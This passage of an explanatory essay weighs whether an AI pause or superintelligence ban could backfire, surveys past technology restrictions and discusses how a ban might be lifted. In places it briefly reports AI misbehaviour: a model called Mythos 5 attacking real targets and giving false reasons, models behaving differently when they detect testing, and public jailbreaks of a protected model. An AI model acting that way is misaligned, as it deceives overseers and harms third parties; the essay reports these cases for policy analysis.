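Alexander is right about what most campaigners want, but the bills so far support Leicht's view. The Sanders–Casar pause, for example, would take effect even if other countries did not join. A legislator could avoid this problem by adding a clause that delays the pause until China and other leading countries have accepted the same limits.

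### Military projects and low limits

Governments might exempt their armed forces from a pause. Bostrom fears that developers would then move from civilian to military work, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. A small group could also use a secret military system to seize power. An international agreement would prevent much of this if inspectors could visit military sites, but governments would be especially reluctant to admit them.

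In the 2023 debate, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that many of these dangers come from setting the limit on training too low. He imagined that, without a limit, powerful AI would arrive in 2030 through a training run of 10³⁰ operations. In that scenario, a limit of 10²³ would be easy to evade and might let other countries overtake America. A limit of 10²⁸ would still delay powerful AI but would be much harder to evade. He suggested starting at about 10²⁶ and doubling the limit each year.

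Another commenter pointed out that a company could train a hundred models, each within a limit of 10²⁸ operations, and then connect them, for a total of 10³⁰ operations. Stein-Perlman also conceded that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, which is why Scher and colleagues chose a much lower limit. A high limit reduces the temptation to cheat but might permit a dangerous model.

### Does safety research need more advanced models?

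Belrose's objection about safety research applies even if every country obeys the pause. Engineers usually improve a complicated system by testing it and fixing the faults they find. If a pause stops everyone from building new models, safety researchers can test their ideas only on older ones.

Belrose gives the years before 2020 as an example. Researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked mostly on theory, and she thinks they achieved little and spread some misleading ideas. One commenter agreed that a year of current research was worth more than ten years of pre-2018 research.

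Others replied that a pause now would be different, since researchers know what kind of AI they are dealing with and have powerful models to study. One commenter estimated that GPT-4 alone could provide material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experiments. Some theoretical work is also useful without new models. Another commenter observed that AI's abilities would stop advancing during a pause, so safety research would not fall further behind, and governments would have more time to write rules.

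The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. Researchers could not have learned from GPT-4 how Mythos 5 would behave during a hacking exercise, so studying newer models does reveal new problems. But AISI did not publish its investigation of that July incident until October. Researchers evidently still have plenty to learn from existing models, and a pause of a year or two probably wouldn't leave them without enough to study.

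Belrose also argued that AI should be easier to align than people or animals, because developers can see and change every number inside a model. She expected training to remove a secret plan to harm people, because the plan would not improve the model's answers. Critics replied that developers can read the numbers without understanding them. A model might also learn to behave well in training and differently elsewhere. Mythos 5's false reasons for attacking real targets suggest that current training doesn't reliably remove bad behaviour, though they are not evidence of a secret plan.

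A badly written pause could hinder safety research in other ways. Belrose feared that researchers would need government approval for experiments that might also make AI more capable. Gyges quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks a ban on openly released models would severely hamper the many outsiders who use them for alignment research. Governments could reduce both problems by exempting safety work and leaving existing models available, but the line between safety and capabilities research is often unclear, and Belrose considers the two "almost inseparable".

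### What if the pause comes too early?

If governments pause years before AI becomes dangerous, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it is needed. Bostrom adds that campaigners could also lose credibility if governments ignore their warnings and no catastrophe follows.

The 2023 letter is the closest thing to a test. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) cited the letter's failure as a reason to expect nothing from the 2025 Statement. The Statement still attracted far more signatures than the letter. But signing a petition requires no sacrifice, and people might be much less patient after a real pause that took away their jobs or useful products.

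Some advocates see an early pause as practice for a later one. A commenter on *AI pause: the case for ASAP* doubted this and compared an early pause to Covid, which taught scientists a lot but may have made the public less willing to cooperate in another pandemic. Bensinger, however, thinks researchers are so unprepared for smarter-than-human AI that they need a long pause, and that waiting until such AI exists would leave them very little time.

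The objection has weakened since 2023 because, by METR's assessment, some models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Governments could also prepare for a pause before starting one. Alexander suggests that America and China set up the monitoring for a triggered pause in advance.

### Polarisation and violence

Bostrom fears that a campaign for a pause could turn AI safety into a fight between political camps, with AI companies uniting in their own defense and playing down the risks. He also fears that some campaigners might become violent. Neither he nor Belrose gives an example of violence over AI, so this fear is based on what has happened in other movements. Anyone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone might consider violence, with or without a campaign for a pause. A lawful campaign could even reduce the danger by giving frightened people something else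 to do.

Belrose also worried that a government that had paused might be tempted to attack one that had not. She quoted Yudkowsky's statement that countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A treaty with more members would leave fewer possible targets, but it would also commit those members to stopping the countries that stayed out.

There is better evidence of ordinary political polarisation. Leicht reports that moderate Democrats called the data-centre moratorium "idiocy" and "China First" within hours of its introduction. He thinks legislators can now reassure donors and voters by condemning a pause, which makes it harder to pass other safety rules. Purser worries that people will come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause.

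Advocates sometimes answer that a radical demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht says this works in climate policy because even a weak law that cuts emissions helps, whereas a weak AI pause may do harm. He also saw no moderates who wanted a gentler version of the pause. Burnham's compact and Casar's "skinny bill", which are more moderate, have appeared since he wrote, but nobody can show that the radical proposals produced them. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* adds that a movement against AI is growing anyway, and that people worried about extinction should try to influence it. Leicht doubts they could influence it enough to secure the international part of a pause.

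### Losing a favourable position

Leicht thinks the present situation is better than it might have been. AI companies already use nearly all the computing power they can get, so there is little overhang. Several private companies compete instead of one government project, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He fears a pause would cost investors so much that the industry would later regroup in a worse form, perhaps under governments or with methods that need fewer chips and are harder to monitor.

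This could happen after an international pause as well. A pause of a few months might do little damage, because companies would still earn money from existing models, but a pause of several years could cost investors who had paid for future models a great deal. Bostrom warns that a recession might make people more hostile towards one another. He also points out that a pause would prolong today's dangers, from AI and from everything else, if more advanced AI could have reduced them. But more advanced AI could also create new dangers, so this is a reason to oppose a pause only for someone who already expects such AI to do more good than harm.

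### Which pauses are most likely to backfire?

| Objection | If one country pauses alone | If all leading countries pause, with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Progress jumps at the end | Applies, and foreign competition makes a gradual restart harder | Applies unless governments limit chips and algorithms or lift the ban gradually |
| Less careful developers take the lead | Applies fully after several months | Applies only to cheats and countries outside the agreement |
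| Work moves to the military | Applies if the law exempts the military | Applies if inspectors cannot enter military sites |
| Safety researchers lack newer models | Applies less, since they may be able to study foreign ones | Applies fully |
| An early pause discredits later ones | Applies | Applies |
| The campaign divides people | Applies | Applies |
| Other dangers last longer | Applies less, since AI still advances abroad | Applies fully |

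Bostrom sees the fewest risks in a pause where the leading developer alone stops and uses up its lead. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, which may take only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but would add the dangers of bureaucracy and military exemptions. An international prohibition would deal better with foreign competitors, but it would also be the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue development elsewhere.

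He suggests a limited alternative if American and Chinese companies are level when dangerous AI is close. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed time, and inspectors would check that no training was happening in their biggest data centres. The overhang would be small after a six-month suspension, because compute growing fourfold a year would only double in that time. Other countries would have little time to catch up, and inspectors could concentrate on a few very large sites. Such a pause would be much less likely to backfire than a long American moratorium, but six months might not be enough to solve the safety problem that led to it.

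## What happened when other technologies were restricted out of fear?

Governments and scientists have restricted technologies out of fear before, and both sides of the argument over AI cite the results. Critics of a ban usually cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where fear may have done more harm than the technology. Advocates prefer to cite human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals, where the restrictions largely worked. Italy also blocked an AI product for four weeks in 2023, and economists measured the effects.

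### Nuclear power

People feared nuclear power because of reactor accidents, radioactive waste and its link with nuclear weapons. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that reactors would supply 56% of American electricity by 2000, but their share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. No federal law banned new plants, but some states restricted them. Since 1976 California has barred new plants unless certain conditions are met, and Minnesota banned them outright in 1994. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which compares cases of technological restraint, regulators kept adding rules until new plants cost too much to build. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than planners expected, which contributed to the shortfall.

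Germany's government agreed with the power companies in June 2001 to phase out nuclear power gradually, and the last reactors closed in 2023, as Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026) recounts. Several had closed at once in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that closing reactors after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from fossil fuels kills people. They used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning program to work out how Germany would have produced its electricity if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An earlier version of the study, from 2019, estimated about 1,100 extra deaths and a higher cost of $12 billion a year.

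Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. As a rough calculation, suppose that an accident like Fukushima costs €200 billion. Spending €3 billion to €8 billion a year to avoid one would be justified only if the closed reactors would otherwise have caused such an accident every 25 to 67 years. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, the ten or so reactors that Germany closed in this period would have one about every thousand years.

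WePlanet (2026), a group that campaigns against the phase-out, estimates a higher toll of 24,000 premature deaths, or roughly 1,600 a year since 2011. But it assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity until 2023, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced part of it.

Prominent advocates of an AI ban agree that the world overreacted to nuclear power. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says the United States "essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry" with onerous rules, and makes similar complaints about medicines and housing. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, calls the slowing of nuclear power "kind of a tragedy" in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Both cite nuclear power as evidence that governments can stop a valuable technology if they want to.

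They are right about that, but the same example shows that governments can stop the wrong technology, even with thousands of reactor-years of data available to correct them. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence. The German case therefore shows that public fear is poor evidence of danger, but not whether fear of AI is exaggerated.

### Genetically modified crops

When companies began selling genetically modified crops in the 1990s, critics feared that the food would be toxic or cause allergies, that the plants would spread their new genes to wild relatives, and that a few firms would control the seed supply. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. It then adopted a strict approval system, and since 2015 it has let member countries ban the cultivation of approved crops, which more than half of them do. European farmers still grow only one modified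 crop on a significant scale, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain.

Farmers in North and South America planted modified crops widely during the same years, so scientists could look for the harm Europeans feared. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no good evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. Some worries about farming proved more reasonable, since weeds have evolved resistance to the herbicides farmers use with many modified crops.

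The restrictions on genetically modified crops did Europeans fairly little harm, because they could afford ordinary food and still import modified soya to feed their animals. Poorer countries had more to lose. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a famine, partly because it feared for people's health and its exports to Europe.

Critics of such restrictions most often cite Golden Rice, which scientists modified to provide vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and many of them die. The rice's inventors announced it in 2000, but the Philippines did not approve it for farmers until 2021, and a court there stopped its cultivation in 2024. Regulation and protests caused only part of the delay, because early versions contained too little of the nutrient and breeders struggled to produce varieties that yielded well.

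A ban on superintelligence could have the same uneven effect. Rich countries would lead the negotiations, but people who can't see a doctor today might lose the most if the ban delayed better medical AI. Advocates of a ban try to avoid this with exemptions, and *Can a technology really be stopped?* supports one for medical AI that is not dangerously general.

### The biologists who stopped

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually put the result, called recombinant DNA, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some scientists worried that a laboratory might accidentally create bacteria that carried genes from cancer-causing viruses or resisted antibiotics, and that these bacteria might escape.

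In July 1974 eleven leading American researchers, headed by Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the most worrying recombinant DNA experiments. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976.

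The rules did not stay strict for long. In one experiment, scientists put the DNA of a mouse cancer virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. After more results like this, NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, and within a few years the guidelines exempted most experiments. American regulators approved insulin from modified bacteria in 1982, so the delay to medicine was probably short. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think that the alarm had been a mistake, but it did little harm.

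Asilomar is the best precedent for a short pause that experts design themselves, but it worked under favourable conditions. The field was small, and hardly anyone was selling a product. A funding agency could punish people who broke the rules by withdrawing their grants. Researchers could also test their fears safely, on weakened bacteria in a sealed room. AI developers can test weaker systems too, but some AI models, unlike bacteria, seem to detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

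The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to apply the new genetics to weapons.

### A treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling weapons that spread disease. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

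The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments were suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody could prove otherwise. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, about two decades after the signing.

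The treaty still had some value. AI Impacts notes that no country openly has a biological weapons programme today, and that there is a strong taboo against the weapons. But the case should alarm anyone who fears superintelligence, because a signatory ran an enormous programme for some fifteen years before an insider exposed it. A hidden AI project might need only a few months, so whistleblowers could be too slow to stop it.

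The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at least provides for inspections, whose absence is the convention's main defect. Large data centres are also easier to recognise than biological weapons laboratories, which use much the same equipment as vaccine factories.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. It had taken 277 eggs to produce one lamb. People feared that attempts to clone humans would lead to miscarriages and sick babies, and many thought copying a person was wrong even if it was safe. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal ban, although some states have one.

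Almost thirty years later, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. The reason may be partly technical, since scientists did not clone monkeys by Dolly's method until about 2017. There has also been little demand, because infertile couples have other ways to have children and cloned babies have no military use. The ban has therefore done little harm, and it has probably prevented some suffering.

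A related taboo covers changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants would inherit. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, Bourgon estimates that tens of thousands of people could do this work on their own, and says they refrain largely because colleagues would ostracise them and funders would withdraw their money. He argues from this that an AI ban would not need a police state, because people who understood the danger would mostly police themselves.

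The taboo did fail once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and he later went to prison. Most of the world learned about it only after the twins were born. A ban on gene editing can survive one such failure because two edited babies do not endanger everyone else, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single superintelligence would.

### The ozone layer

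Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed serious damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

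Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. As the evidence grew and substitutes improved, governments tightened the deadlines, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The treaty paid poorer members to switch and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues propose similar trade restrictions for AI chips.

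The world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the planet by about 2040. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent more than two million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2100. The estimate uses a model of a world without the treaty, but direct measurements of the atmosphere support the model's chemistry.

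Monitoring also exposed violations of the protocol. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after China took action. Foreign stations could detect the gas because it drifted across borders, but training a forbidden AI model releases nothing that a foreign sensor could pick up, apart from heat.

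Advocates of an AI ban can fairly cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as proof that all countries will give up a profitable product to prevent a disaster. But most countries did so after scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer, and they could buy refrigerators that used other chemicals.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on OpenAI's ChatGPT because of concerns about privacy, not AGI. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI made changes, and Italians regained access on 28 April.

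The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky treated the block as a natural experiment. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, publicly records much of what they do. If programmers' output changed in Italy after the block but not in neighbouring countries, the block was probably the cause.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France after Italy blocked ChatGPT. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That figure refers only to the chance that a user released a finished version of some software on a given day, which is normally about 2.4% and dropped by 1.2 percentage points among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their total activity didn't change significantly,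 and users without an affiliation showed no clear effect.

In 2024 the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered over 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They compared four working days before the block with four after it. This time they found no significant overall effect on output, although programmers closed fewer "issues" (reports of bugs and other tasks). Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they could not recognise as wrong, and cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect.

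A third paper, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite result. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by the number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes, was 6.4% lower in Italy during the block. Among the newest quarter of users it was 15.2% lower, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Italians also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often, though the evidence for this was weaker.

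Bonabi and colleagues think the earlier research covered too few days to detect the real effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because their estimates show a drop of about 8% in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The middle two weeks show no clear drop. The papers also used different comparison countries and measures of output, which may explain the disagreement. The safest conclusion is that the block did not change programmers' output very much, and it is unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

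During the block, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found signs in both of their papers that Italians quickly turned to getting around the block with software that disguises a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues doubt that either workaround made much difference to their results.

The block affected other work too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that financial analysts in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. In an earlier paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, they reported that the block hurt the share prices of small and young Italian companies most. Investors may have expected those companies to gain most from AI.

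Italy took away a product that people were already using. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would not do that, so the episode is a better guide to the Sanders–Casar bill, whose list of forbidden abilities covers some existing AI. The bill would probably cause more disruption than Italy's ban did, because people rely on AI far more than they did in April 2023, and a permanent law would not end after four weeks.

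### Why some restrictions held

Four features help to explain the different results. This table compares them, with advanced AI in the last row.

| Technology | Military value | Substitutes | Can outsiders detect a violation? | Cost of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Some, because fuel plants can also serve weapons | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Easily | Very high |
| Modified crops | None | Ordinary crops | Yes, with a genetic test | Moderate |
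| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Possible, as the Soviet Union later showed | Few | Rarely | Low |
| Human cloning | Almost none | Other fertility treatments | Usually only after a birth | Moderate |
| CFCs | Little | Good ones within a few years | Yes, in the air | Moderate |
| Biological weapons | Some | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely | Low for a government |
| Advanced AI | Very high | Existing AI for many tasks, but nothing as capable as superintelligence | Large data centres yes, small sites and research rarely | Very high, but falling |

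Advanced AI is hardest to restrict because of its military value. No government thought it would lose a war by giving up CFCs or reproductive cloning. Biological weapons are the closest match in the table, but even they were easier to give up, because a country with nuclear weapons did not need them and a disease could infect the attacker's own soldiers. A government that expects superintelligence to defeat its enemies would have far more reason to break a ban.

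The main advantage a ban on AI would have is that leading models are expensive to develop. A competent biologist can edit an embryo, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. AI Impacts adds that it is easier to prevent an invention than to stop it from spreading, since an imitator already knows that it works and may have the design. This favours acting before superintelligence exists, particularly because anyone who stole a finished AI system could copy it at almost no cost. The cost barrier will shrink if AI keeps getting cheaper to train.

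AI Impacts also doubts that research simply moves to whichever country has the loosest rules. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but AI Impacts says theirs were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because Chinese companies are only months behind American ones and already train competitive models.

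Most of the successful global restraints that AI Impacts collected have lasted about fifty years. That is long enough to cover the halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind, but it is little evidence of whether a ban could last for centuries. Heninger, who wrote the comparison, also uses it to argue that stopping AI need not lead to dystopia.

### How far to trust the precedents

People usually choose these cases to support a conclusion. AI Impacts was looking for technologies that people had resisted, so its list contains many successes, and it acknowledges that most technologies never face a ban. Opponents of regulation cite Golden Rice but overlook thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries that approved it. The United States largely escaped because the regulator Frances Kelsey kept asking for more evidence. We therefore can't learn how often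 fear leads to a bad ban by counting the cases on each side.

A second bias is that people can find out a restriction was too strict only if somebody goes ahead with the technology. Scientists learned that recombinant DNA was safer than they had feared by resuming the experiments. Europeans can judge their caution about genetically modified crops because Americans ate them, and Germans can compare themselves with France, which kept its reactors. With human cloning, everyone stopped, so nobody knows how many cloned babies would have been healthy.

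If superintelligence were banned worldwide, researchers would have no country without a ban to compare against and no record of any disaster the ban prevented. They could still learn something about the risks from weaker systems and from theory, as chemists did with CFCs before anyone saw a hole in the ozone layer.

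## Could a temporary ban be lifted again?

Biologists ended the recombinant DNA moratorium after seven months, once they had agreed on safety rules to replace it. In March 2011 Germany's government shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what it said would be three months, and they never restarted. A ban meant to last until AI is safe could be lifted or become permanent, because somebody has to decide that AI is safe and the ban may continue if nobody does.

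Whether a ban is worth having also depends on how it would end. In the earlier example, a permanent ban was as bad as extinction, so halving a 10% extinction risk justified a ban only if the ban had less than a 5% chance of becoming permanent.

### Who would decide?

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence doesn't specify who would judge whether its two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and public support, have been met. Max Tegmark, whose institute published it, says the vagueness was deliberate. He argued in Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* that a broad demand creates the political will for experts to work out the details. In an earlier exchange that thezvi reports, he pointed out that people called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour".

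That is a fair defence of a vague call for a ban. But nobody expected to lift the ban on child labour, so nobody had to define the conditions for lifting it. How long a conditional prohibition lasts depends on how those conditions are defined.

The first condition is a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", which is stricter than a consensus that it *can* be. Scientists might agree that a safety method works and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. To agree that it will be done safely, they would have to predict how companies and governments will behave, and computer scientists have no special skill at that.

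Suppose governments would lift a ban only once nine in ten AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction below 1%. In the 2023 survey described earlier, 38% put it at 10% or more, so at most 62% could have put it below 1%.

Whoever chose the experts could largely decide whether the ban was lifted. Many alignment researchers entered the field because they were worried about AI, while researchers at AI companies could earn a great deal if the ban ended. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Tegmark that he puts the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control of superintelligence above 90% if governments don't regulate it. A panel that included both would be unlikely to reach a consensus soon.

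Public support is easier to measure, but the Statement does not specify whose support would count. If lifting a worldwide ban required a majority in every country, one country could keep it in force for all the others. AI companies could also run advertisements about cancer cures just before a vote, and their opponents could try to delay the vote until after an AI accident.

People may also oppose lifting the ban for reasons unrelated to safety. Ball said he would not worry much about the result if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He fears a panel of trade unions and other interest groups that might block a harmless model because it threatens jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He would start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that their system will not overthrow the government.

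But Tegmark also said that some religious leaders signed the Statement because they thought superintelligence would harm human dignity, and that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders signed because they feared workers would come to depend on handouts. Although such a broad coalition makes a ban easier to pass, it also makes the ban harder to lift, because proof that superintelligence could be controlled would not satisfy these signatories.

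### Can anyone show that it is safe without building it?

Ball's main objection is that theory alone can't show whether superintelligence is safe, so researchers would have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a confined setting. Under a ban, only a "specially sanctioned group" could do this, which would give that group a monopoly. The group might be a cartel of governments, which already control armies and police. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his first response to the Statement, in which he called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

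Ball told 80,000 Hours that the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years is "upwards of 80%". The safety test bothered him more than the word "prohibition". He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever, since a permanent ban needs no safety test and therefore no official project to carry one out. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who signed the Statement and had assumed that the conditions for lifting the ban were there to win over people like Ball. thezvi doubts that Ball would have kept quiet.

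Tegmark replied that other industries manage to show that their products are safe. Before building a nuclear reactor, a company must calculate that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely, and it may choose any design that meets the standard. He also compared AI with medicines.

The reactor comparison suits Tegmark better, because the calculation comes before construction. But engineers can make that calculation only because they understand the physics and have tested the parts. The medicine comparison helps Ball, because a drug company makes its drug and tests it on people before anyone approves it for sale. The Statement would prohibit development, not just sale. For most of the debate Tegmark defended something closer to licensing, and Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself.

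Others questioned whether a sanctioned project must be a monopoly. Simeon, a critic quoted by thezvi, argued that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Research on dangerous viruses, which Tegmark raised in the debate, is an example. Scientists need special laboratories and prior approval for some of it, but there are many such laboratories in many countries. But each extra project adds a chance of an accident. If one project had a 2% chance of losing control of its system, ten independent projects would have an 18% chance that at least one did. A single project would be safer in this respect but would concentrate more power.

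The blogger Scott Alexander asked Ball why even a government monopoly would be worse than letting companies race. The answer depends largely on how dangerous the race is. Ball's greatest fear is tyranny, so if the risk of an AI takeover really is 0.01%, he is right to worry more about the monopoly. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would probably accept a good deal of concentrated power to reduce it.

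On the narrower point, that a conditional ban eventually leads to an official project, the people who drafted the treaty seem to agree with Ball. Scher and colleagues list four possible conditions for lifting their halt:

- a strong field of alignment research with a record, over years, of solving problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
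- a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution"

They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems. If so, years of success with weaker systems could not fully show whether superintelligence was safe, and the project would have to build it to find out.

Governments could make that step smaller by gradually raising the limit on training compute. Going from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁷ takes ten doublings, and researchers could test the new models after each one. They would only have to show that the next model was probably not much more dangerous than the last, rather than prove in advance that superintelligence was safe. This would not help if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly between one doubling and the next.

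### How other treaties end

Treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight treaties or pairs of treaties on weapons and the environment. None has criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Most only set out how a single country can leave.

Several arms control treaties let a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea used one to leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, though many governments do not accept that it left legally. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, even let a single member end the treaty for everyone. After a minimum term, a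 member had only to give two years' notice, without a reason, as Japan did.

A fixed term does not guarantee that a ban will end either. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

Finke proposes four tests for an exit condition. The most important is accuracy, which means that governments can meet the condition only when the danger has passed, even if someone tries to cheat. The next is sovereignty, or how much freedom the agreement leaves its members. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, and precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before. The table gives Finke's ratings.

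| Way out | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Low to medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, which experts might judge | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
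| Conditions that members set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

International law lets the parties to any treaty end it if they all consent, even if the treaty provides no exit. If a ban has a fixed end date, companies can prepare for that date and lobby every government at once. If the ban ends only when a global AI project exists, any country essential to the project can prolong the ban by refusing to join.

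If a ban could be lifted only in the absence of AI incidents, it would probably be permanent. A database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, more than one a day, with 211 of them attributed to people acting maliciously. Anyone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause an incident on purpose. Finke's rating of "medium" for this requirement's accuracy therefore seems generous.

Preparedness gets the best rating for accuracy. It includes alignment research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. A council of experts could judge it, but governments may not want to hand over such a decision and might weigh the dangers differently from the council. They could instead ask the council a narrower technical question, such as whether anyone can make a protected model produce harmful answers.

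Finke describes an experiment that shows how such a test can mislead. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the challenge was open to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have lifted its ban too soon.

### Five years or no limit?

Nobody can yet define adequate preparedness, so Finke recommends deciding later. The restrictions would start at once and last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The members would then have to agree on the conditions. Otherwise, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

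Finke borrowed this idea from the treaties on the ozone layer. In 1985 governments promised mainly to do research, and they agreed on binding limits two years later. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, so Finke would impose the limits first and leave only the exit conditions for later.

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that starts building a data centre large enough to catch up. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing leading AI, Finke would allow no withdrawal at all.

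The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much harder to end.

| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| If governments cannot agree what to do next | The ban continues | The ban ends |
| Notice before leaving | Twelve months | Four months |
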